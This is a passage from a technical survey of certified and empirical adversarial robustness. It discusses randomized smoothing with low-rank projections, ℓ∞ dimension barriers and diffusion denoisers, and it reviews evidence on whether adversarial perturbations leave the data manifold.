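To prove this, Cohen and colleagues find the worst-case base classifier for a perturbation v, which moves the centre of the noise from x to x + v. Among all base classifiers with the same p at x, the worst is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to v. Its probability of giving the winning label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖v‖ is less than R. Since f could be this classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

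For a neural network, p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of x to guess which class the network predicts most often, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to that class, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

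### Noise inside the subspace

The ambient dimension d limits how large σ can usefully be, even though it does not appear in the formula for R. A larger σ helps only if f can still classify the noisy copies, and noise in d dimensions has length about σ√d. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi and colleagues compare this length with that of the input. If x has length √d, noise in every direction is as long as x when σ = 1. If x also lies close to a k-dimensional subspace V, noise confined to V has length about σ√k, so σ can rise to √(d/k) before the noise is as long as x.

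The same factor appears in the amount of noise a robust classifier is sure to withstand. Suppose f is correct at every point within distance ε of x. In d dimensions, nearly all noisy copies of x stay within that distance if σ is slightly below ε/√d. After projection onto V, σ only has to be slightly below ε/√k.

The actual gain can range from nothing to √(d/k). A linear classifier whose weights lie in V is already unaffected by noise outside V, so it tolerates the same σ with or without projection. Projection helps classifiers that respond to noise outside V, such as networks that retain part of their initial weights after training.

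Projecting onto V never lengthens an ℓ2 perturbation, so a radius certified inside V also holds for the original input. Gaussian noise in all d dimensions projects to Gaussian noise with the same σ inside V, so it is enough to put Π in front of an ordinary network as a fixed linear layer and smooth the combined network.

### Training and results for ℓ2

The training algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues has four steps:

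1. Run principal component analysis on the training images, without their labels, and let Π project onto the leading components. For CIFAR-10, they kept 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel.
2. Set the noise level to λ√(d/k) times the level for a comparable network without projection, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.
3. For each training image, use ten steps of projected gradient descent to look for the perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε that most increases the loss of the smoothed network. The average output over four noisy copies stands in for the smoothed network.
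4. Update the weights on the perturbed images, and repeat steps 3 and 4.

The baseline was a 2019 method by Salman and colleagues, which uses the same adversarial training for smoothed networks but without projection. With certified accuracy of at least 0.35 required at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, ordinary accuracy was about 0.5 for the baseline and about 0.65 for the network with projection. At very small radii the baseline was better, because projection discards some detail from the images.

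These 2020 results do not show that networks can use the full factor of √(d/k). With 200 of 1,024 dimensions the factor is 2.26, but the best value of λ was 0.5, so the noise and the certified radius at a given p were only 13% larger than in the baseline. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from more consistent predictions under noise, perhaps because the network no longer had to learn which directions to ignore.

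### The √d barrier for ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε has ℓ2 length at most ε√d, so dividing a certified ℓ2 radius by √d gives a valid ℓ∞ radius. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4. A certified ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore guarantees that the prediction stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most 4.6 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Other kinds of noise cannot do much better in general. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) considers noise that certifies an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier, given a fixed gap between the probabilities of the top two labels. It proves that the variance of this noise must be at least of order ε²d in 99% of the coordinates. The noise distribution must stay almost the same after any shift the adversary can make, since otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and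 change its output. An ℓ∞ adversary can make shifts of length ε√d in at least d/2 orthogonal directions. The noise has to spread over a comparable distance in each of these directions, so its average variance per coordinate is of order ε²d.

On images with a fixed range of pixel values, noise this strong eventually hides the image as d grows. Blum and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is close to the best possible general method. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of noise that is independent in each coordinate. For p above 2, the largest ℓp radius that smoothing with such noise can certify shrinks like 1/d^(1/2−1/p).

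Both results must hold for every base classifier, including ones that respond to changes in any direction. A classifier f(Πx) cannot respond to off-manifold changes, so the barrier does not fully apply to it. The ∞→2 norm of Π limits how far an ℓ∞ adversary can move the projected input, so Awasthi and colleagues divide the ℓ2 radius by this norm, instead of by √d, to get an ℓ∞ radius.

### Bounding the ∞→2 norm

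A certificate needs an upper bound on the norm, because dividing by too small a value would overstate the certified radius. A search that finds a bad perturbation gives only a lower bound.

The squared norm is the maximum of xᵀΠx over vectors x whose coordinates are between −1 and 1. The maximum always occurs at a vector whose coordinates are all −1 or 1, and there are 2^1,024 such vectors for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image. For other matrices in place of Π, this maximisation includes NP-hard problems such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. It remains NP-hard for projections, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely.

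The semidefinite relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector, and each product of two signs with the inner product of their vectors. Standard convex optimisation methods can solve the relaxed problem. Every choice of signs is still allowed, so the relaxed maximum is never below the true one, and classical results show that it is at most π/2 times as large. Since this factor applies to the squared norm, the norm and hence the certified radius are off by a factor of at most √(π/2), about 1.25.

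General-purpose solvers are slow on matrices of this size, so Awasthi and colleagues use a faster method based on a simple inequality. Give each coordinate a positive weight α_i, with the weights adding up to d. Divide each entry Π_ij by √(α_iα_j), and let L be the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. Then

xᵀΠx ≤ L·(α₁x₁² + … + α_dx_d²) ≤ L·d,

so √(Ld) is an upper bound on the ∞→2 norm. The algorithm starts with equal weights, which give the trivial bound √d. At each step it raises the weights of coordinates where the current solution breaks the limit of 1 and lowers the others. Every step gives a valid bound, so stopping early can only make the certificate more cautious.

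For the line through (0.6, 0.8) in the plane, equal weights give a bound of √2 ≈ 1.414. Weights proportional to 0.6 and 0.8 give L = 0.98 and a bound of 1.4, which is the exact norm.

### Finding a projection with a small norm

The projection must also preserve the images. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) minimises the reconstruction error, the part of the data that projection loses, but does not control the ∞→2 norm. Awasthi and colleagues take the first few components from ordinary PCA and the rest from sparse PCA, which favours directions that use few coordinates. They try several splits of the k components between the two methods, bound the norm of each resulting projection, and keep the one with the lowest bound among those with an acceptable reconstruction error.

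Sparsity is a sensible target because the squared norm is at most the sum of the absolute entries of Π and at least that sum divided by k. The procedure is a heuristic and may miss the best projection, but the bound on the norm is valid for whichever projection it finds.

*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, by Awasthi and colleagues, had already given an algorithm with a guarantee. The guarantee applies when some projection of rank at most k has norm κ and loses a share η of the data's total squared length. For any γ between 0 and 1, the algorithm then finds a projection of rank at most k whose norm is at most a constant times κ/√γ and which loses at most (2 + γ)η. If the rank may exceed k by a factor of order 1/γ, the bound on the loss falls to (1 + γ)η.

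The algorithm first optimises over a larger set of matrices, those with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 that sum to at most k. It then discards eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, keeps at most k of the others, and raises their eigenvalues to 1. Discarding an eigenvector never increases the maximum of xᵀXx, where X is the current matrix, and raising the eigenvalues increases it by a factor of at most (1 + γ)/γ.

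With γ = 1, these steps and the relaxation allow a norm of up to √π·κ, about 1.8κ, and a loss of up to 3η. The constants do not depend on d or k, which is a strong result for a problem that is NP-hard to solve exactly. But the largest possible saving for CIFAR-10 with 600 dimensions is a factor of 2.26, so increasing the norm by a factor of 1.8 would cancel most of that saving. The algorithm also relies on the ellipsoid method, which is too slow in practice, so the later work uses sparse principal component analysis.

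### The certificate in the cosine basis

Awasthi and colleagues applied the heuristic to the discrete cosine transform coefficients of CIFAR-10 images, again keeping 200 dimensions per colour channel, or 600 in all. The bound on the norm was about 17.5 for each channel and 30.22 for the whole image, compared with 55.42 without projection. This is fairly close to the minimum possible for 600 dimensions, which is √600, or about 24.5. At the same ℓ2 radius, the certified ℓ∞ radius is 1.83 times as large as without projection. Certified accuracy was clearly higher than the baseline's over a range of ℓ∞ radii.

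This certificate limits the change in each wave strength rather than in each pixel. Raising every pixel in one channel by t changes a single wave strength by 32t. With an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, the certificate permits a change of 0.033 in any wave strength, and so a uniform brightness change of only about a quarter step on the 0-to-255 scale. For pixel changes, the divisor remains √d for any projection that preserves brightness.

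Awasthi and colleagues argue that robustness in the cosine basis is desirable in its own right. They added random perturbations to CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel value by at most 0.09, and found that perturbations concentrated in a few cosine coefficients were easy to see. A perturbation that people cannot notice should therefore be small in both the pixel and cosine bases. This is a reason to want a certificate in each basis, but the cosine certificate does not solve the usual ℓ∞ problem.

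### Later smoothing methods in fewer dimensions

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, also project onto principal components before smoothing, but they describe the whole set of certified perturbations instead of the largest ball inside it. If the certified radius within the subspace is R, the classifier withstands every perturbation v whose projection Πv onto the subspace has length at most R. This set is a cylinder that extends without limit in the off-manifold directions.

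The cylinder's size is the volume of its intersection with the cube of possible images. With 450 components on CIFAR-10, the median certified volume was about 10^1,202 times that of standard smoothing, while ordinary accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball needs a radius only 2.5 times as large to gain that much volume. The radii inside the subspace were similar to those from standard smoothing, so nearly all the gain came from directions outside the subspace.

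The gain still protects against real attacks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a network that had no projection, perturbing only the low-variance components. These attacks succeeded about as often as unrestricted ones when the perturbations could be roughly four times as large in ℓ∞ norm. But an adversary who can choose any direction will attack within the subspace, where projection did not increase the radius.

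In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) split each image into two interleaved sub-images with half the pixels each. They smooth a separate classifier on each sub-image and average the probabilities. The certified ℓ2 radius is the sum of the two radii, divided by √2. If both classifiers were as reliable under noise as one that sees the full image, the radius would grow by a factor of √2.

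They are motivated by a bound on the certified ℓ2 radius that they describe as shrinking like 1/√d. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise. For Gaussian noise this radius is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in any dimension. It shrinks with d only if σ does, and their illustration sets σ to 1/√d.

Splitting does not help a linear classifier that relies equally on both halves. If an input is at distance M from the boundary, each half alone gives a distance of M/√2, and the combined certificate is again M. Any gain must come from neighbouring pixels carrying much of the same information. With networks trained on noisy images, splitting raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet. Xia and colleagues report larger gains with a diffusion denoiser, but they recombine the two noisy halves before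 denoising. Each classifier's input then depends on both halves, which violates the theorem's conditions, so those figures are not strictly certified.

### Diffusion denoisers

The most effective recent methods remove the noise before classification. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an existing diffusion model followed by an existing classifier makes a good base classifier. The certificate remains valid because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any f. A denoiser acts somewhat like a projection onto a curved manifold, since it removes the parts of the noise that do not look like natural images. But unlike Π, it can lengthen a perturbation, so it provides no certificate without smoothing.

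*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports certified accuracies for this approach, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. With that many copies, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ, which explains the zeros in the table.

| Data set and noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
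| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

At radius 1.0, certified accuracy is much higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet images have far more coordinates. The ImageNet denoiser works on images of 256 by 256 pixels, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which uses the same denoiser. These images have 196,608 coordinates, 64 times as many as CIFAR-10 images. The two rows also use different networks, but a large d does not prevent useful ℓ2 certificates. Cohen and colleagues had explained that larger images can tolerate more noise because averaging neighboring pixels reduces it. Averaging each 4-by-4 block shrinks a 224-pixel-wide image to 56 pixels and divides the noise by 4, so the larger image can tolerate about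 four times as much noise.

The ℓ∞ barrier is still a serious problem for images with 196,608 pixel values. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 1.0/√196,608 per pixel value, or about 0.6 brightness steps.

Sun and colleagues' method chooses a noise level for each image. One smoothed network picks σ, and another classifies the image with that σ. The certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On CIFAR-10, a single fine-tuned system had 57.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, 45.3% at 0.5 and 6.7% at 2.0. On ImageNet, the method does worse than the table's fixed σ = 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5, but it reaches 17.0% at 2.0, where the fixed level certifies nothing. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) instead improves the classifier that follows the denoiser with an adversarial training objective, which raised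 certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7% at radius 0.75 and 3.8% at radius 1.0.

The low-rank network from 2020 had a certified accuracy of at least 35% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, compared with 28.6% for a diffusion denoiser with an existing classifier. The comparison gives the older method an advantage, because Awasthi and colleagues trained their network for robustness at about this radius and the diffusion system had no such training. Still, the result suggests that linear projection remains competitive at large radii, where its loss of detail matters less.

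### Certificates and the number of examples

Neither principal component analysis nor the diffusion model for ImageNet needs labels. An inaccurate projection lowers accuracy but never invalidates a certificate, because the proof holds for any projection Π. The main theorems in the two papers by Awasthi and colleagues concern a given classifier or data matrix, but do not bound the number of labelled examples needed to reach a target robust risk.

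A simple bound follows from the formula for R. Let η be the average error of the base classifier on projected inputs with noise added. If the smoothed classifier fails within distance ε of an input, the base classifier must mislabel at least a share Φ̄(ε/σ) of that input's noisy copies, where Φ̄ = 1 − Φ. The share of such inputs is at most η divided by this number, so

R_ε ≤ η / Φ̄(ε/σ).

For ε = σ, robust risk is at most 6.3 times the error under noise, and for ε = 2σ it is at most 44 times that error.

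Robust learning then reduces to ordinary learning from noisy inputs in k dimensions. If some candidate classifier has error well below η under noise, standard results show that on the order of VC dimension/η examples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to find one with error at most η. For half-spaces on the projected inputs, this number grows in proportion to k instead of d.

The condition on the candidate is stronger than robustness at radius ε, because noise with σ = ε has length about ε√k and can move an input far outside the ball of radius ε. A half-space can easily meet the condition, since only the noise component perpendicular to its boundary matters. A classifier with a highly curved boundary may not meet it, and families of such classifiers can have a VC dimension exponential in k.

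## Whether adversarial perturbations of trained models leave the data manifold

The codimension account predicts that successful attacks on real networks point off the data manifold. They usually do, but so does almost any small change to an image. If CIFAR-10 images vary locally in 24 of 3,072 directions, a random perturbation has more than 99% of its squared length off the manifold. To test the account fairly, researchers therefore have to compare attacks with random perturbations and check whether a network would withstand attacks confined to the manifold.

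### Tests for an unknown manifold

Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural images, so researchers approximate it, often with a generative model that turns a short list of hidden variables into an image. If an attack changes only these variables, the resulting images count as on-manifold, which can be misleading if they are unrealistic. A small change in the hidden variables can also change the pixels greatly, and sometimes the true label.

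Principal component analysis treats the leading components as the manifold and the rest as off-manifold directions. This works for flat data, but a curved k-dimensional manifold can bend through many more than k linear dimensions. If k is 24 and the leading subspace has 500 dimensions, a random direction inside that subspace has 95% of its squared length off the manifold. A local version fits a flat space through an image's nearest neighbours, but this fails when the neighbours are so far away that the flat space cuts across a bend.

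Local dimension estimates use the number of data points within distance r of an input. For an input on a flat k-dimensional manifold, this number grows like r^k. For an input at height h above the manifold, a ball of radius r meets the manifold in a smaller ball of radius √(r² − h²), so the number grows like (r² − h²)^(k/2). The estimated dimension is the slope of this curve on logarithmic scales, which is

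k·r²/(r² − h²).

At h = 0.7r the estimate is about twice k. A high estimate is therefore a sign that an input has left the manifold, but harmless noise also raises the estimate.

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) proposed measuring local intrinsic dimension because estimates of data density can miss the spatial properties of adversarial regions. Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, summarise its result as a consistently higher local dimension for adversarial examples in a network's hidden layers. They found the opposite pattern in the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which had a lower dimension for adversarial inputs than for natural ones. A detector based on this difference caught more than 92% of attacks on CIFAR-10, but the difference is not evidence about whether the attacks left the manifold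 of images.

### Attacks on a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided most of these problems by creating data with a known manifold. Their FONTS data set contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the 28-by-28 image, so k is 6 and d is 784.

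They attacked trained networks with projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, then searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about the full length of the perturbation, and the attacks left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same pattern on EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, when they projected onto the space spanned by each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

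Random perturbations would give almost the same result. If the manifold were flat and had these dimensions, a random perturbation would move a point off the manifold by 99.6% of the perturbation's length for FONTS and 97% for EMNIST. The experiment therefore confirms that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but it doesn't show that the networks are unusually weak in off-manifold directions.

The experiments on training-set size are more informative. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and tested them with ordinary and on-manifold attacks. The on-manifold attacks changed the transformation parameters of FONTS images, or the latent variables of a generative model fitted to each class of the other data sets. More training data reduced both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but had almost no effect on the success rate of ordinary attacks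 unless the network was adversarially trained. This fits the theory of untrained directions, in which clean examples cannot change a network's off-manifold response.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, because such images could have appeared in the test set. In support of this, training on them reduced test error on FONTS, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller where the generative model fitted the data less well. They also found that ordinary adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many FONTS images to match the clean accuracy of standard training. This comparison concerns clean accuracy and does not measure robust sample complexity.

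*GeoDetect* (2026) reports more recent evidence from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. The vectors of adversarial images had more of their energy in directions where those of clean images usually have little. The paper also includes a lemma that the vectors leave the clean manifold, but the lemma assumes a formula for the best attack that already shrinks the high-variance components most. The experiment is better evidence than the lemma, though it measured CLIP's representation of the images, not their pixels.

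### Errors on high-dimensional spheres

Even if on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, a network with almost no test error can still be vulnerable to them when k is large. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (a version of *Adversarial Spheres*), using concentric spheres of radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, so k was 499.

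A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that returned the point to its sphere after every step still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two points in a random sample of 10,000 were 1.25 apart.

For a given error rate, the errors are farthest from a typical point on the sphere if they form a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's area is near the equator, so even a cap with a small share of the area is close to most points. In d dimensions, the average distance to an error is at most about z/√d, where z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, this limit is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.74 in 10.

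This limit reconciles the result with that of Stutz and colleagues, whose manifolds had about 6 to 10 dimensions. In both cases, on-manifold adversarial examples are points that could appear in a test set. When k is small, a low test error means that most inputs are far from these points, but when k is large, the test error must be extremely low for this to be true.

Gilmer and colleagues also studied a network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. The network classifies both spheres perfectly if each of 500 coefficients is between 0.59 and 1. Every coefficient was in this range after training on 50 million points, but more than half were outside it after training on one million, although the estimated error rate was already below one in 10 billion. Robustness on the manifold therefore required more data than near-perfect accuracy did, even though only one direction led off the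 manifold.

Other learners need far less data on the same problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a graph that links any two points closer than a chosen threshold. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. A threshold slightly above 1.41 links the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated. The graph gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest training set. Nearest neighbour fails on the same data because an outer point is usually closer to inner points than to other outer points.

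The sphere results also do not show that the shortest attacks stay on the manifold. Even the best classifier changes its output after an off-manifold step of about 0.15, the distance from each sphere to the surface midway between them. The on-manifold errors were slightly farther away, at 0.18.

For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues compared a trained network with two artificial sets of errors, each consisting of all images beyond some hyperplane.

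| Set of errors on MNIST | Error rate | Average distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a hyperplane across the highest-variance direction | 1% | 6.59 |
| Beyond a hyperplane across a low-variance direction | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Errors of a trained convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |

The first row shows that MNIST's geometry, unlike that of the spheres, does not force errors to be close to typical images. The second row shows that a very accurate classifier can still have an error close to almost every image if its mistakes lie in a direction in which images barely vary. The trained network is between these extremes.

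### Attacks confined to an approximate manifold

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), Xiao, Yang and colleagues asked how vulnerable image classifiers remain when the adversary must stay on the manifold. Their first attack changed the hidden variables of a generative model. The table gives accuracy under this attack and under ordinary projected gradient descent.

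| Data set | Training | Ordinary attack | Generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | standard | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary attacks. For networks with standard training, this was true only on CIFAR-10, and by a small margin. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was large on all three data sets, but the comparison is unequal because the ordinary attack had the same pixel limit as the attack used in training, while the generative attack had no pixel limit. There is no particular reason to expect adversarial training to protect a network against changes much larger than those it was trained on.

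Training on generated adversarial examples gave the reverse result. On MNIST, it raised accuracy under the generative attack to 96.8%, but accuracy under the ordinary attack was only 2.1%. Training on both kinds of example gave about 96% accuracy against each attack, so a model could have both kinds of robustness on this simple data set.

Their second attack limited the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, which makes the comparison fairer. It cut a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about 5% when unrestricted, 12% when restricted to the 500 highest-variance principal components, and 22% when restricted to the 500 lowest-variance components. Both subspaces have the same dimension, so neither gave the attack more directions to search. The network was therefore somewhat more sensitive to changes in high-variance directions, which is the opposite of what the codimension account would suggest.

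These attacks may still have left the manifold, since 500 is far above any estimate of k for CIFAR-10. They show that attacks can succeed in directions in which images vary across the dataset, but many of those directions may lead off the manifold at a particular image. An adversarially trained network had 58.7% accuracy when attacks were restricted to one set of 1,000 components and 66.4% when they were restricted to the other. Xiao and colleagues assign the lower figure to the low-variance components, which contradicts their conclusion and is probably a slip.

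### Intrinsic dimension and nearest neighbours

In *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack* (2021), Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues argue that a high intrinsic dimension k makes data vulnerable even without off-manifold directions. They study retrieval, in which a system ranks stored items by their distance from a query. They consider moving the query towards or away from a target item, and measure how this changes the target's place in the query's ranking and the query's place in the target's ranking. Razmjoo and colleagues summarise the result for nearest-neighbour classifiers by saying that the expected perturbation needed to change a label is inversely proportional to k.

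In higher dimensions, a smaller relative change in distance can move an item from nearest to 100th nearest. If the number of items within distance r grows like r^k, where k is the dimension, the 100th nearest item is 100^(1/k) times as far away as the nearest. That is 10 times as far for k = 2, but only 21% farther for k = 24. For large k, the necessary relative change is about ln(100)/k.

This measure is relative, so it does not imply that the absolute perturbation shrinks. With a fixed number of items, the nearest one is usually farther away when k is larger. A new ranking also changes a classifier's answer only if the new neighbours have a different label. By the cover argument of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, a nearest-neighbour classifier can be robust at any k, given enough examples.

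### Where the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. Huang separates two of them. The first, on which robust risk depends, is which inputs on the data manifold are close enough to the decision boundary to be vulnerable, and how much probability they have. The second, which concerns the angle of an attack, is whether a particular attack can reach the boundary, and by what path through the ambient space. An attack can leave the manifold even though every input it threatens lies on it.

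Networks can therefore make errors on the manifold even though ordinary attacks leave it. Stutz and colleagues found both kinds of error in the same networks. Their evidence, like that of Gilmer and colleagues, contradicts the stronger claim that networks are reliable on the manifold and fail only outside it.

The disagreement about which directions networks are most sensitive to is more genuine. Shamir and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 network more sensitive than chance would predict to perturbations off a fitted 128-dimensional manifold. Xiao and colleagues found more sensitivity to perturbations along high-variance components than along low-variance ones. Both results could be correct if networks are most sensitive in directions of intermediate variance, which could lie outside the fitted manifold but among the leading 500 components. Neither study tested this.

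Findings on how k affects robustness are also mixed. Amsaleg and colleagues associate a higher k with greater vulnerability, whereas in the simulations of Haldar and colleagues, raising k at a fixed d made networks more robust. The first result concerns relative distances between neighbours and the second concerns networks trained on a particular arrangement of clusters, so neither supports a general rule for all classifiers.

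### Intrinsic dimension across layers

*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) uses the on-manifold and off-manifold distinction to explain why adversarial training affects some models differently from others. Its preprint version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), reports that on CIFAR-10, adversarial training typically raises robust accuracy by about 40 percentage points and lowers clean accuracy by about 8. On AGNEWS, a set of news articles sorted by topic, adversarial training typically raises the robust accuracy of language models that encode text for classification by about 10 points and their clean accuracy by about 1.

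Their explanation is that off-manifold adversarial examples improve robustness while on-manifold ones improve clean accuracy, much as Stutz and colleagues found, and that which kind an attack produces depends on the layer where it acts. If a layer's activations have a low intrinsic dimension relative to their number of coordinates, most perturbations of that layer are off-manifold, as the chance calculation implies.

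Altinisik and colleagues estimated the dimension of each layer with the two-neighbour method. Separately, they estimated the off-manifold share of attacks by projecting each adversarial example onto the leading principal components and measuring the part that was lost. The relative dimension was lowest in the early layers of three vision models and three text-generating models, including LLaMA-2-7b, but in the last layer of the encoders BERT and RoBERTa. Adversarial training normally perturbs the first layer, so the theory predicts that it will improve robustness more in vision models than in encoders, and that encoders will become more robust if training perturbs their last layer instead.

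The table gives accuracy averaged over three attacks that replace words. FreeLB++, an existing method, perturbs the first layer, and SMAAT, the new method, perturbs the last layer.

| Encoder | Data set | Standard training | First layer (FreeLB++) | Last layer (SMAAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AGNEWS | 34.2% | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| BERT | IMDB | 8.7% | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| BERT | YELP | 8.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% |
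| RoBERTa | AGNEWS | 30.5% | 55.8% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa | IMDB | 3.8% | 18.1% | 72.9% |
| RoBERTa | YELP | 15.7% | 39.9% | 82.6% |

SMAAT left clean accuracy within 0.5 points of standard training in every case. It was about three times as fast as ordinary adversarial training because gradients did not have to pass through the whole network. Consistent with that speedup, the preprint reports that SMAAT used 25–33% of the usual GPU time, but the 2025 abstract describes the same figures as a reduction of 25–33%.

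The experiments do not establish that intrinsic dimension caused these large gains. When BERT was trained on YELP, robustness rose as the perturbations were applied to later layers, but relative dimension fell with depth, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. SMAAT also froze the rest of the encoder and trained only the final classifier, which is a substantial change in itself. In vision and text-generating models, the first layer has the lowest dimension, so SMAAT is the same as standard adversarial training and provides no separate test.

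Results for safety filters, which detect harmful requests, suggest that factors other than relative dimension also matter. RoBERTa and BERT both have their lowest relative dimension in the last layer, but on one data set of harmful prompts with adversarial text added, SMAAT raised RoBERTa's detection rate from 0.3% to 96.8% and BERT's only from 26.4% to 51.6%.

### The inputs a network assigns to a class

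In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli study the network's categories rather than the data manifold. They define the perceptual manifold of a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to the class with probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class probability until it exceeds 0.9.

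They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways:

- The participation ratio is (λ₁ + … + λ_d)²/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²), where the λ_i are the variances along the principal components. It equals m if m components have equal variance and the rest have none.
- The two-neighbour method uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. On a k-dimensional manifold, this ratio exceeds t with probability t^(−k). The estimate is too low unless the number of samples is exponential in k, so for networks it is only a lower bound.

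| CIFAR-10 samples | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | 20 to 24 |

Across 18 networks, both estimates tended to fall as robust accuracy rose. A standard ImageNet network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the input space, so every image lies close to every class. They conclude that a network can be robust only if its perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as human concepts.

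The correlation is informative, but the dimension estimates describe how widely a particular sample spreads, not the dimension of the set it comes from. If a network's output is continuous, every image in the set has a small surrounding region that also belongs to the set. The set therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions for every CIFAR-10 network, however robust. The same is true of the images that a person would call a cat, because faint noise in any pixel leaves the cat recognisable. The comparison is between samples of images generated from noise and samples of photographs.

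The result depends strongly on the starting point. Uniform noise has equal variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072. For standard networks, the samples hardly moved from their starting points and kept almost the same ratio. Any set that comes close to nearly every noise image would produce this result, even if its volume were tiny. Samples that move only a short distance must keep the high dimension of the noise, so this finding partly overlaps with the finding that noise lies farther from the perceptual manifolds of robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues treat that greater distance as a second confirmed prediction.

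Their theoretical link between dimension and distance is also too weak to explain ordinary attacks. They model a perceptual manifold as an ellipsoid placed at random in the input space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, its typical squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. Even the smaller figure corresponds to a distance of about 7, which is about four times the length of the longest perturbation allowed at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

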